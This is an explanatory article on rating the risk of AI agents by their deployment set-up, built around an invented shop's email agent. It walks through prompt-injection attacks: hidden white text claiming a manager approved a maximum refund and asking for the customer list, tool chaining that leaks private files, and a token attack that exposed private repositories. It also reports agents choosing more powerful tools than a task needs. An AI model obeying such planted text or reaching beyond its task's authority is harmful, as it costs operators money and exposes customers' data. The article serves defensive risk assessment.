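# Assessing the risk of an AI agent when the harm depends on how the systems it touches are set up

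## Why the same agent is harmless in one system and dangerous in another

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, receives the result and uses it to choose its next step. Companies use agents to write software, search the web, sort email and answer customers. Assessing the risk of an agent means judging how much harm it could do and how likely that harm is, usually before an organisation releases the agent, buys it or gives it access to something valuable.

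Assessing an agent's risk is harder than assessing a chatbot's, because most of an agent's harm happens in the mailbox, database or payment account it can reach. Two companies can run the same model with the same written instructions and face quite different worst cases, because one lets it only read orders and the other lets it issue refunds. Responsibility is also split. A developer trains the model and tests it before release, an operator connects it to its own systems, and an evaluator, who may work for either or neither, has to assess the risk of the resulting system.

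### How text becomes an action

A language model on its own produces text. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) therefore defines an agent by its tools, which let it run code, call other programs or send messages. A tool (called a plugin when it comes as an add-on) is a function the agent uses to read from or act on another system. That other system, such as a mailbox or a payment service, is the downstream system. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, memory and tools, and it may ask a person to approve a tool call before sending it. A permission is a rule about which calls may go through, and either the harness or the downstream system can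 enforce it.

To issue a $20 refund, the model writes structured text that names the refund tool, the order and the amount. The harness checks that the tool is on its list and that no approval is outstanding, then sends a request to the payment service with credentials the operator stored in the harness. The payment service checks the credentials and its own limits, moves the money and returns a confirmation, which the harness adds to the model's next input. Unless someone has built a check for it, none of these steps tests whether the customer deserved the refund, so an undeserved refund also reaches the payment service as a valid request from an authorised account.

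*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mistake in a conversation usually remains text, while in live software the same mistake can delete a file or cause an unintended transfer. The paper also distinguishes the action a model selects from the permission the system finally exercises. The model may request $20 with credentials that would allow $20,000, and the credentials limit what can go wrong.

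Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, divides an agent into the language model, the tools, the environment in which they run, and the authority the agent holds. Risk arises when that authority exceeds what the task needs and untrusted input can influence how the agent uses it. This doesn't require a software bug, and Goel assumes that every underlying system works as designed. The developer controls the model, but the operator chooses the tools, the environment and the authority.

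### A shop's customer-service agent in three set-ups

In this invented example, a small online shop uses an agent to handle its customer email. The model and its written instructions are the same throughout, and only the tools and limits differ.

| | Set-up A | Set-up B | Set-up C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | Email and orders | Email and orders | Email, orders and customer records |
| Replies | Drafts them; an employee sends them | Sends them itself | Sends them itself |
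| Refunds | None | Up to $50 each; the payment service rejects more | No cap |
| Customer records | No export | No export | A plugin can export them all |

None of the three systems is unusual. A shop might begin with A, move to B when the employee tires of approving replies about late parcels, and end up with C because a new plugin came with an export function that nobody switched off. Letting the agent send replies instead of only drafting them doesn't require a better model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats an agent's autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from its capability and the environment it operates in.

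### One hidden instruction

Now a stranger writes to the shop, asking where a parcel is. Below the question, in white text on a white background, the stranger has added that a manager has already approved the largest possible refund on the order, and that the reply should include the shop's customer list.

This is indirect prompt injection, an attack in which instructions hidden in content the agent reads change what it does. The attacker never logs in to the shop's system or speaks to the agent's user. *Who Is Your Agent Serving? (2026)* describes the problem as a mismatch of authority between a user with a legitimate task, an agent doing that task, and an outside source the agent consults. Being free to write anything in the email gives the stranger no authority over what the shop pays out.

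Prompt injection works because a language model has no reliable way to separate instructions from data. Database software can keep a command separate from the data inside it. A language model instead receives a single stream of text and predicts what comes next, as David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. Developers can train models to give less weight to instructions in outside content, but David C doubts that they will ever eliminate the problem.

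If the model obeys in set-up A, the demand for money leads only to a failed call or a promise in a draft, because the model has no refund tool. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI (2026)* makes the general point that nobody can hijack an agent into sending email if it cannot send email. But the employee can still send the draft, so set-up A is close to harmless only while someone reads the drafts. If the order lookup covers every customer, a draft may quote another customer's address, and a person who approves two hundred drafts a day may not notice.

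In set-up B, the $50 refund goes out, along with the reply and any order details the model put in it. The cap limits the size of each refund but not how many are issued. To stop an attacker who sends the same email from forty addresses, the shop needs a second limit, on refunds per day or per customer.

In set-up C, the agent can make any payment the payment service will accept. It can also use the plugin to produce a file of every customer's record, then use the email tool to send that file outside the shop. Each tool does a job the shop might reasonably want, but using one after the other causes harm. The shop may recover the money, but it cannot take back customers' addresses once they have been sent.

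To find the worst case of an injection quickly, David C suggests asking what would happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools. In A, the stranger gets a notepad and a view of the orders. In B, the stranger gets the shop's outbox and a supply of $50 refunds, and in C, the till and the customer list. David C also passes on a design rule, that a model handling information from some party should have no more privileges than that party. The rule is sound, but following it strictly would cost the shop money. It forbids B, the set-up that saves the shop money, as well as C, because no shop lets strangers issue their own refunds.

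Filtering out anything that looks like a command does not solve the problem, because a false statement can also mislead an agent. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a refund and states that a department head has approved it. The statement about approval contains no instruction, but it may be false. A defence that made the agent ignore all such statements would make it ignore genuine approvals too.

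*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. In nearly every scenario, a successful attack also had to leave no trace in the agent's final answer to its user. The participants could see the whole conversation and knew which tool call they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for a single exchange, not as a forecast of real attacks.

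Some models have since become much harder to attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reported that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time on a benchmark drawn from such competitions. They succeeded 9.2% of the time against the strongest model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most.

### Capability, propensity, severity and risk

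Discussions of agents often run four different things together.

Capability is what a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations (2025)* cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". The shop's model can write a valid refund request in all three set-ups, including the one with no refund tool to receive it.

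Propensity is what a model tends to do. *The Loss of Control Playbook (2025)* ties the term to real deployment conditions, including prompts and safety mechanisms. For the shop, the relevant propensity is how often the model acts on a stranger's hidden text.

Severity is how bad the result is if the failure occurs. Risk combines severity with the likelihood of the harm in existing deployments. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities (2025)* recommends rating impact and likelihood on separate five-point scales. It also notes that impact varies with use, since an invented fact may be tolerable in marketing copy but unacceptable in a legal document.

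For one kind of attack, the relation looks roughly like this:

expected harm = P(attack arrives) × P(agent obeys) × P(no safeguard stops the call) × loss

The second factor is propensity and the last is severity. Capability is a precondition, because an agent that cannot carry out the instruction adds no risk even if it tries to obey. Under the formula, an agent that reads a lot of email can also be at high risk even when each attempt rarely succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 0.5%, the lowest rate in the competition, the chance over a thousand attempts is more than 99%. The true figure would be lower, because real attempts are not independent and a shop may notice the first few hundred.

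Changes to the shop's settings affect the four quantities differently:

| Change | Capability of the model | Propensity | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee must approve each reply | Same | Much the same | Same if a bad reply gets out | Lower |
| The payment service caps refunds | Same | Much the same | Lower | Lower |
| The operator rewrites the agent's instructions | Same | May change | Same | May change |
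| The operator adds an export plugin | Same | May change | Higher | Higher |

The capability column is open to dispute because capability can be defined in different ways. Chen and colleagues hold that it depends on deployment, since tools, memory and recovery mechanisms affect what an agent achieves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)* uses the word only for the agent's abilities and adds that a narrow ability can become consequential through a powerful interface. The choice of definition matters little as long as the evaluator records which tools the model had when it succeeded.

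An agent's propensity changes with settings. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave an older open-weight model business emails that invited a reply. The model sent replies about half the time when the user had asked only for a summary, and nearly always when the user had authorised replies. The interface matters too. Anthropic found that the success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1% when Claude Fable 5.1 operated a graphical interface, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it called tools directly.

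Safeguards can reduce successful attacks without making the model obey attackers less often. In Anthropic's browser tests, the success rate dropped from 2.64% to zero with the full safeguards on. Those safeguards inspect incoming content and also block dangerous tool calls, so part of the drop may come from calls that the model made and a filter blocked. Of the 29 attacks that succeeded without the safeguards, 21 came in sessions where another filter had passed the work to an older model, so a setting can also affect which model answers.

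Goel tested changes of setting directly by running an agent built on GPT-5.1 through each scenario ten times before and ten times after the change. Removing secrets from the agent's environment cut unsafe runs from 100% to 0%, and so did checking scripts against a policy before they ran. Filtering injected instructions out of files cut unsafe runs only from 90% to 50%. Ten runs on synthetic tasks cannot establish a rate, but taking away the means of harm did more than filtering what the model read, as one would expect from the formula.

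### What the developer cannot see and the operator has not tested

The developer of the shop's model may have thousands of test results but has never seen how the shop uses it. Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and reported that it could not reliably link separate requests into one session or see whether a person later reviewed an agent's output. A and B can look identical to the developer because both produce the text of a reply, and if the employee approves the reply in the shop's own email program, the developer has no record of the approval.

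In that study, about 80% of calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% seemed to involve a person, and 0.8% looked irreversible. These averages are reassuring, but Anthropic warned that such averages can obscure the riskiest uses. It counted calls rather than deployments, so one busy coding agent outweighs a great many small shops, and a shop running set-up C would barely affect the averages.

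The operator of a shop's email agent can look up its own refund cap, but it seldom has attack results for its own combination of model, tools and limits, and published results from other setups are a poor guide. VentureBeat pointed out how widely Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, varied between two such setups. No attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, while a single attempt had a 17.8% success rate on a graphical interface without safeguards.

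*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* observes that the less a deployer knows about operating conditions, the more evaluation has to rely on capability. For the shop, capability is the least useful of the four quantities because it is the same in A, B and C. Testers can't easily make up for this missing information by testing harder. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2025)* judged that current tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

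The evaluator might still publish a single score, such as 7 out of 10 on a severity scale like CVSS, which security teams use for software flaws. The owner of set-up A may then pay for controls the shop does not need, and the owner of set-up C may do too little. Neither can tell from the score which set-up the evaluator had in mind, or whether anyone tested it.

To produce a usable rating, the evaluator first describes the configuration, then states what the tests assume about access, safeguards, defenders and users, and scores the flaws with a scheme that can account for the configuration. Nobody can test every set-up, so the evaluator has to choose a sample and build test environments that behave like the real systems. Finally, the evaluator combines the results with how common each configuration is, and revises the rating when the settings change.

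## Describing the configuration that is being rated

Before scoring, an evaluator has to decide whether the score will apply to the model alone, the model with its harness, or the whole deployment, which also includes the tools, the credentials and the settings of the downstream systems. The shop needs a rating of the whole deployment, because a rating of the model alone would be the same for set-ups A, B and C.

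It is not always obvious what a deployment includes. When a vendor runs the agent on the shop's behalf, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* treats the vendor and the shop as joint deployers of a single agent. A customer who uses their own agent to write to the shop adds a second agent, which the shop does not govern and may not notice. The description should therefore state who can send messages to the agent and whether any of those senders may be software.

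### Evidence that the model alone is the wrong unit

In *AGENTS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on every pairing of four harnesses with five models. They made 328 test cases from 76 office tasks by planting an attacker's text in the user's message, an uploaded file, a web page, an add-on, the agent's memory or a tool service. In one task, the agent had to merge four policy files into a staff manual. The planted memo falsely claimed the personnel department's authority and came with a table of invented personal data. The run counted as unsafe if that data appeared in the manual. Each of the 20 pairings went through every case once in July 2026, and 68.0% of the 6,560 runs were unsafe.

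| Unsafe share of runs | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex | Spread between harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6% | 65.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 1.8 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 83.2% | 79.3% | 81.1% | 4.0 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.6% | 77.4% | 76.5% | 89.9% | 13.4 points |
| MiniMax-M3 | 59.8% | 58.2% | 61.6% | 65.9% | 7.6 points |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 51.2% | 46.3% | 46.3% | 51.2% | 4.9 points |
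| Spread between models | 38.4 points | 36.9 points | 32.9 points | 38.7 points | |

Changing the model moved the unsafe share by 33 to 39 points, while changing the harness moved it by 2 to 13. The model is therefore the first thing to compare when choosing between these systems. But a result for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code would understate its unsafe share in Codex by 13 points. An evaluator can't correct for this by adding a fixed amount for each harness, because the safest harness varied by model. OpenClaw was safest for three of the models and Hermes for the other two, on a second measure that leaves out safe runs where the agent may never have met the planted text.

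Some of the small gaps are probably noise. At a rate of 65%, the standard error would be about 2.6 points even if all 328 cases were independent, so the 1.8-point spread for GPT-5.5 is no evidence of a difference.

The route by which an attack arrives may matter as much as the model. In five sets of cases matched on task, tactic and intended harm, text planted in a web page made 32% of runs unsafe, and text planted in an add-on made 73% unsafe. Those five sets came from only two tasks. Zhou and colleagues also report an average gap of 41 points between routes across all 32 matched sets, but that figure is weaker than it looks because each comparison was between single runs. Two runs that each had a 68% chance of being unsafe would differ about 44% of the time by luck. Still, the operator decides which routes exist, and a rating of the model with its harness leaves those routes out.

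The experiment has other limits. The attacker wrote each text in advance and could not adapt it, so a persistent attacker might do better. Each harness had its own prompts and permission behaviour, and Zhou and colleagues do not claim that either the harness or the model caused a given difference. They released no code or data. For some harms, an attempt that the environment blocked still counted as unsafe. By that rule, a failed refund call in set-up A would count the same as a successful one in set-up C, so the 68.0% measures propensity more than harm. The experiment also used the same downstream services for every pairing, so it supports rating the model together with its harness, but not including refund caps and credentials. The case for including those rests on examples like the shop and on tests like Goel's, which changed the settings.

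### Model, tools, environment and privileges

Goel describes an agent as A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the model, T is the tools, E is the execution environment and P is the authority the agent holds. E includes the files, network access and stored secrets of the machine or container where the tools run. The notation has no separate letter for the harness, so an evaluator should record the harness's name and version next to the model's.

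P is the hardest to pin down, because it includes whatever the agent can bring about indirectly. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, offer a definition that an evaluator can apply. An agent's effective authority is the set of pairs of an operation and a resource that it can cause the deployment to perform, whether directly or through a credential or tool server within its reach. "Refund, any order" is one such pair. If P is that set, and P_task is the smallest set that would let the agent do its job, then the excess is

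P \ P_task

that is, everything in P that is not in P_task. Privilege exceeds what the task needs whenever this difference is not empty. For the shop, P_task contains reading a customer's email, looking up that customer's order, replying to that customer and paying a small refund. Set-up C adds paying any amount, exporting every customer's record and writing to any address. Counting the surplus pairs would be a poor measure of danger, since the export alone outweighs a dozen harmless extras.

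Agents use privileges they don't need when they have them. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents over 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary more than 30% of the time. In one of Goel's scenarios, the agent used a command line in 40% of runs although simple file tools would have been enough. Restricting it to an approved list of tools cut that to zero. Task success fell from 70% to 60% with the restriction, a difference of one success in ten runs.

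### What to write down

An inventory makes P a concrete list that someone can check, and gives testers a standard to measure behaviour against. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), for instance, checks whether each action stays within the permitted tools, resources and information flows, so someone must first specify what is permitted.

For each tool, the entry should give the operation, the resources it reaches and whether it reads or writes. "Access to the customer database" is too vague, because it could mean looking up one customer by order number or exporting all of them. The evaluator should take the list of tools from the running system, since bundled tools are easy to miss. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which a program called an MCP server offers a set of tools. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) counted more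 than 90 tools on GitHub's official MCP server, including some that delete files or logs, and found that most host programs give users no easy way to allow only a safe subset.

The next entry is whose credentials each tool uses. The agent may have its own account, use the account of the person it is helping, or share a company-wide one. The credentials, not the task, determine which data the agent can reach. If the login gives access to ten years of orders, the inventory should list all ten years, even if the agent normally reads only last week's.

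The entry for an approval step should record which calls wait for a person, what that person sees and how often they refuse. Users of one vendor's coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, according to figures cited by Parkinson and colleagues. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, but if reviewers almost never refuse, there is only weak evidence that the step works as a safeguard. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes how people choose "Always Allow", or click through prompts by habit, until the agent's effective permissions are wider than anyone intended.

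Memory belongs in the inventory because hidden text can stay there after the email that carried it is gone. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, text already in the agent's memory was the most effective of the six routes, with an unsafe share of 92% on their second measure. If the shop's harness keeps notes between emails, one stranger's message could affect the reply to the next customer.

Outbound channels include every route by which information can leave, such as email and web requests. Goel points out that secrets also escape through logs and error messages. It is useful to record whether the agent can choose the destination for each channel.

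A plugin's name alone does not determine what it does. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, almost all host programs enable new tools as soon as a server adds them, without asking the user. The inventory should therefore give each plugin's exact version and note whether it updates itself, so that readers can tell when the description is out of date.

The last part of the configuration is the downstream system's own settings, such as refund caps, daily limits, export rights and the time allowed for reversing a payment. These are easy to overlook because they are often in another company's control panel. The $50 cap in set-up B is one of these settings, and it holds even if the model and the harness both fail.

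### AgentRiskBOM and the inventory for set-up C

Software companies already keep a bill of materials, a list of the components in a product, to find out quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) extends this idea from what an agent is made of to what it may do. The record is a structured file with ten groups of fields. Whoever fills it in can mark a field as unknown or not applicable, and can refer to an existing component list instead of copying it.

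Set-up C would look roughly like this.

| Group | Entry for set-up C |
|---|---|
| Identity | Customer-service agent; owned by the shop's manager; in live use |
| Model | Name and version; hosted by its developer |
| Prompts and policy | Version of the written instructions; no filter on incoming email |
| Tools | Read email; send email; look up orders; issue refunds; look up customer records; export customer records |
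| Memory and data | All email, orders and customer records; notes kept between emails: unknown |
| Orchestration | Harness name and version; no web browsing or code execution |
| Autonomy and authority | No approval step; a payment key with full rights; the manager's own login for customer records |
| Other agents | None connected; customers' agents may write in |
| Audit | The payment service logs refunds; nothing logs exports |
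| Provenance | Author and date of this record; the export plugin updates itself |
| Downstream settings (added) | No refund cap; export of all records allowed; email to any address, with attachments |

The last row is an addition, because none of the ten groups specifically covers limits that the downstream system enforces. An evaluator could include a refund cap in the description of the refund tool, but a separate row makes the cap harder to forget. If the evaluator left it out, the refund entries for B and C could look the same. The "unknown" under memory is also useful, because the shop can ask the vendor about it.

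Dutta and Moharir filled in the record for 13 documented open-source agents, covering coding agents, agents that answer from retrieved documents and multi-agent systems. Seven of the 13 combined high autonomy with powerful tools. They also wrote 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories and checked whether a reviewer would have the fields needed to notice each category that applied. AgentRiskBOM had those fields in 100% of cases, compared with 10.5% for an ordinary software bill of materials and 20.9% for one made for AI models. The 100% is not very informative, because Dutta and Moharir designed the fields with these risks in mind, but the two low figures indicate how little a list of components reveals about an agent's authority.

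In another test they made 33 changes to the records, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and a comparison program identified all of them. Every change was to a field in the record, so the test did not cover undeclared changes. The records also showed how hard it would be to reconstruct an incident. On a 100-point scale for logging and similar evidence, coding agents averaged 34.6 and document-answering agents 21.0. Such evidence matters because damage can be hard to spot from the result. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, 97% of the unsafe runs still completed the user's task.

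Dutta and Moharir also compute a risk score from the record, as do several of the tier schemes for agents. A second formula they tried ranked the agents similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, but gave the same label, such as "moderate" or "high", only 46% of the time. The inventory is therefore more dependable than the label, though only as accurate as its entries. They ran no live attacks, and they say the record is not a safety certificate.

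### Permissions the agent inherits

An inventory often understates an agent's reach because the agent inherits permissions that someone granted for another purpose. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. If the user connects it with an older type of access token that covers every repository the user can reach, it gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write to those repositories. In a reported attack on this kind of set-up, a malicious instruction in a public repository caused an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found.

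A token limited to reading a single repository would have prevented the attack. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access. Operators tend to grant enough permissions for every task at once, so the agent doesn't need most of them during any one task. An inventory of permissions should therefore list the tasks it covers, because otherwise nobody can tell which permissions are excessive.

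Sometimes the agent has more authority than the person using it. Goel describes a company assistant that runs under company-wide credentials, so an employee can ask it for source code that the employee could not open directly. Listing only the user's permissions would understate the agent's. Giving the agent only the requesting user's permissions removes this mismatch, but it requires more administration and prevents some tasks from working.

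Authority can also be indirect. In another of Goel's scenarios, the agent runs in a locked-down container but can start an automated build that has access to live systems. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) adds the case of an agent that cannot read sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it. If the shop let its agent approve requests for staff accounts, the agent would have a route to the customer list even without a tool for reading it. To find such routes, the evaluator has to check what each tool can trigger as well as what it returns.

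### Plugins that do more than they declare

The shop might fill in the tools row from a plugin's own description, which is risky because the description may be incomplete. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two online marketplaces. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads and follows using whatever access it already has. The standard format lets authors list the tools a skill uses, but only 770 of the 6,061 skills with readable descriptions listed any, and 59% of those lists left out something the skill could do.

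Even a complete list of tools would give a false sense of control, because listing a tool removes the confirmation prompt but does not stop the skill from using other tools. The format also has no field for declaring access to passwords and keys, so a reviewer has no declaration to check against the skill's contents. Pandey and colleagues found signs of such access in 13% of the skills, and half of them could run commands on the user's machine.

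Scanning for malicious plugins is not enough, because four in five of the roughly 1,600 skills at the two highest levels of exposure gave no sign of bad intent. The export plugin in set-up C would be one of these. Trying a plugin out is not enough either, because only about one skill in twelve ran a command during its single trial session, although half had the means to. Whoever compiles the inventory needs to read the plugin's files as well as watch it run.

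These figures call for caution because a language model inferred what each skill could do, and because Metano Labs, which employs three of the authors, built and operates the scanner. The sample also left out the most popular skills and the unused ones, so the percentages don't describe the marketplaces as a whole. Missing declarations are simpler to count, and they are reason enough not to rely on declarations.

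### Rights that arise from combining tools

An inventory can describe each tool server accurately and still miss what an agent can do by combining them. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes a case, reported by the security firm Snyk, in which an agent used one server to fetch web pages and another to convert files to plain text. A web page with hidden instructions could make the agent read a private file with the second server and send the contents out through the first. Each call looked valid on its own, and neither server's inventory entry would include the ability to send private files to outsiders.

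The components of such a chain are common. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) found at least one tool that could be part of one on 370 of 1,360 MCP servers (27%). In Pandey and colleagues' sample, 397 skills combined access to credentials with a way to send data out. These counts measure the opportunity for leaks, and no data leaked during the counting.

Checking every pair of tools soon becomes tedious, since 40 tools make 780 pairs, and it can miss attacks that need three tools. It is quicker to mark each tool for three properties: whether it brings in content that outsiders can write, whether it reaches private data, and whether it can send something out or change something. If the agent's tools cover all three properties, an attacker may be able to link them. Parkinson and colleagues add that the check should include every tool the agent has had since its session began, because information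 stays in the model's input after the agent loses permission to read it.

In set-up A, the agent reads strangers' email and private orders but can't send anything itself, so it lacks the third property as long as an employee reads the drafts. Set-up B has all three properties, because the agent can put order details into a reply. A strict rule against combining the three would forbid B, just as David C's rule on privileges does. Set-up C also has all three, so the check flags both B and C. The shop has to look at the entries for reachable data and downstream settings to see how much more it could lose under C.

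## Choosing deployment assumptions for a dangerous-capability evaluation

An inventory describes one deployment, but a developer has to test a model before anyone deploys it. The developer must therefore make assumptions about the tools, settings and safeguards the model will have. These assumptions matter most in a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network on its own.

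Developers use the results to decide how much protection a model needs and who should get access to it. In August 2026 OpenAI tested an unreleased model, Astra, and could not rule out that it had "Critical" cyber capability, the top level in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and planned tests by government agencies and safety organisations. By early September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*.

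The owner of a small shop will probably never commission such a test, but they rely on the results when choosing a model and must choose between the same assumptions when testing the finished agent.

### Four assumptions and what their results prove

In the table below, an agent passes if it does not do the dangerous thing. Reports on hacking tests often use "pass" to mean the opposite, that the model succeeded in breaking in.

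| Assumption | For the shop's agent | What a pass proves | What a fail proves | Who tends to favour it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | Whatever the vendor and plugins switch on at installation | The product resisted these attacks as shipped | Customers who change nothing are at risk | Vendors, and buyers comparing products |
| Typical settings | Set-up B, if most shops run something like it | Most customers are probably safe from these attacks | The harm is likely to be common | Operators and insurers, who want to predict incidents |
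| Reasonable worst case | Set-up C | Plausible deployments are probably safe from these attacks | At least some plausible deployments are dangerous | Security teams, and buyers with a lot to lose |
| Everything permitted, safeguards off | Set-up C, with a model that does not refuse and any extra tools the testers find useful | The model probably lacks the capability, if the testers tried hard enough | The model has the capability, whether or not any real deployment would let it cause harm | Government institutes, and developers deciding on a release |

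Anyone can reproduce a test of default settings by installing the product. The results also apply to many real deployments, because many operators never change the defaults. But defaults are not always the safest settings. For example, the export function in set-up C was on by default. A vendor can also get a good result by shipping the product with useful functions turned off, knowing that customers will turn them on.

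Typical settings give the best forecast of how many incidents will occur, but the tester needs to know what operators run, and developers often can't see this. A test that uses them can also miss the deployments that matter most. Suppose that 98 of 100 shops run set-up B and would each lose $500 in a successful attack, while the other two run set-up C and would each lose $100,000. If attackers succeed equally often against each shop, the two running set-up C account for 80% of the expected loss.

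The reasonable worst case is the most harmful configuration that a competent operator might plausibly run. This covers the two shops, but people can disagree about what "competent" and "plausibly" mean. A payments specialist, for example, might say that no competent operator leaves refunds uncapped. Evaluators can address such disagreements by looking for evidence, such as the vendor's installation guide or a survey of deployments. Under a comparable rule in CVSS, the scorer assumes that the configuration an attack needs is already in place.

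Testing with everything permitted can mean several things, because a model has more than one layer of safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) distinguishes three levels of access for outside evaluators: the ordinary interface with its filters on, the same interface with the filters off, and a "helpful-only" model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. With only the filters off, the model may still refuse, so it may pass because of its refusals, and an attacker who bypassed them would get a different result.

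Results carry over between configurations in only one direction. Let *A(c)* be the set of actions that configuration *c* allows an agent to complete, and *W(c)* the worst harm the agent could cause there. Then

if *A(c₁)* ⊆ *A(c₂)*, then *W(c₁)* ≤ *W(c₂)*

so a convincing pass in set-up C would also cover A and B, while a fail in C leaves A and B undecided. The rule concerns what an agent could do. What it does in a test may not follow the rule, since an agent's choices can change with its tools.

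A pass is also harder to establish than a fail. One success is enough to demonstrate a capability, but if an agent fails to cause the harm in all of *n* independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), with 95% confidence. For twelve attempts, that is 22%. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that capability is often measured as success under given conditions, whereas many uses require reliability, meaning repeated success. Attackers don't need a reliable agent if they can easily retry.

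### Affordances, from an auditing framework to current rules

These choices rest on the idea that risk depends on what a model has access to as well as what it can do. Lee Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models, set this out around the start of 2024 in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*. They used "affordances" to mean the resources and opportunities a system has for influencing the world, such as an email account or a payment key.

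They then distinguish three kinds of capability. Absolute capabilities are what a system could do with any affordances, contextual capabilities are what it can do with those it has now, and reachable capabilities include what it could do after using its current affordances to gain more. In set-up A, the shop's model has the absolute capability to issue a refund but not the contextual one. Refunds would become reachable if the agent could persuade the employee who reads its drafts to connect the refund tool. These terms resolve much of the disagreement over whether adding a plugin changes an agent's capability, because a plugin changes the contextual capability but not the absolute one.

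Sharkey and colleagues wanted auditing to increase with both capabilities and affordances. By that principle, the shop should reassess its agent when it adds the export plugin, even though the model is the same.

The idea has since entered European rules. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), written for developers of the most capable models, extends the assessment beyond the model to the system's architecture, integrated software and the computing power it uses when running. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, praised the chapter's annexes for their lists of dangerous capabilities, propensities and affordances.

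The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the testing requirements in Appendix 3.2 of the Code. Developers who sign the Code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning methods for getting a model's best performance, such as better prompts, more tools, more computing time or extra training. The elicitation must match both what potential misusers could manage and the context in which the developer expects people to use the model.

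These two demands lead to different tests. To match a capable misuser, the developer of the shop's model would test it with its filters evaded and with whatever harness an attacker might build. To match the expected use, the developer would connect it to email, orders and refunds. But "expected" could mean anything from typical settings to the reasonable worst case, so a developer who expects operators to cap refunds might test only with a cap. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, drafted a sample policy based on the Code. The policy also calls for safety margins and for external validity, which means that results should hold outside the test.

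The Code is voluntary. Developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and the Commission's enforcement powers over them began on 2 August 2026. The Code is written for model developers, so it does not require a shop that connects a model to its payment service to do any testing.

The companies' own safety policies sit nearer the permissive end. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists the versions in force in late 2025:

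- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, of April 2025, called for the most capable settings, the best available harness and a version of the model that almost never refuses.
- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, of May 2025, told testers to assume that attackers might get round safeguards or steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They were therefore to test without safety mechanisms that could hide a capability.
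- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, of September 2025, aimed to give models the harness and other additions likely to appear in systems built on them.

The wording of Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies concerned an attacker, while Google DeepMind's also fitted an ordinary company building a product. All three policies left the settings of downstream systems, such as refund caps and export rights, to the operator. The companies revise these policies, so anyone reading a test report should check which version applied.

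The number of attempts a model gets is also an assumption. The Future of Life Institute found that some biological and chemical evaluations reported "pass@5", the share of tasks a model solves at least once in five tries. A model that succeeds 20% of the time on each independent try would score 67% on that measure. A reader who doesn't know whether a report uses the single-try or five-try rate could badly misjudge the model.

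### Zero Energy: a test with safeguards off

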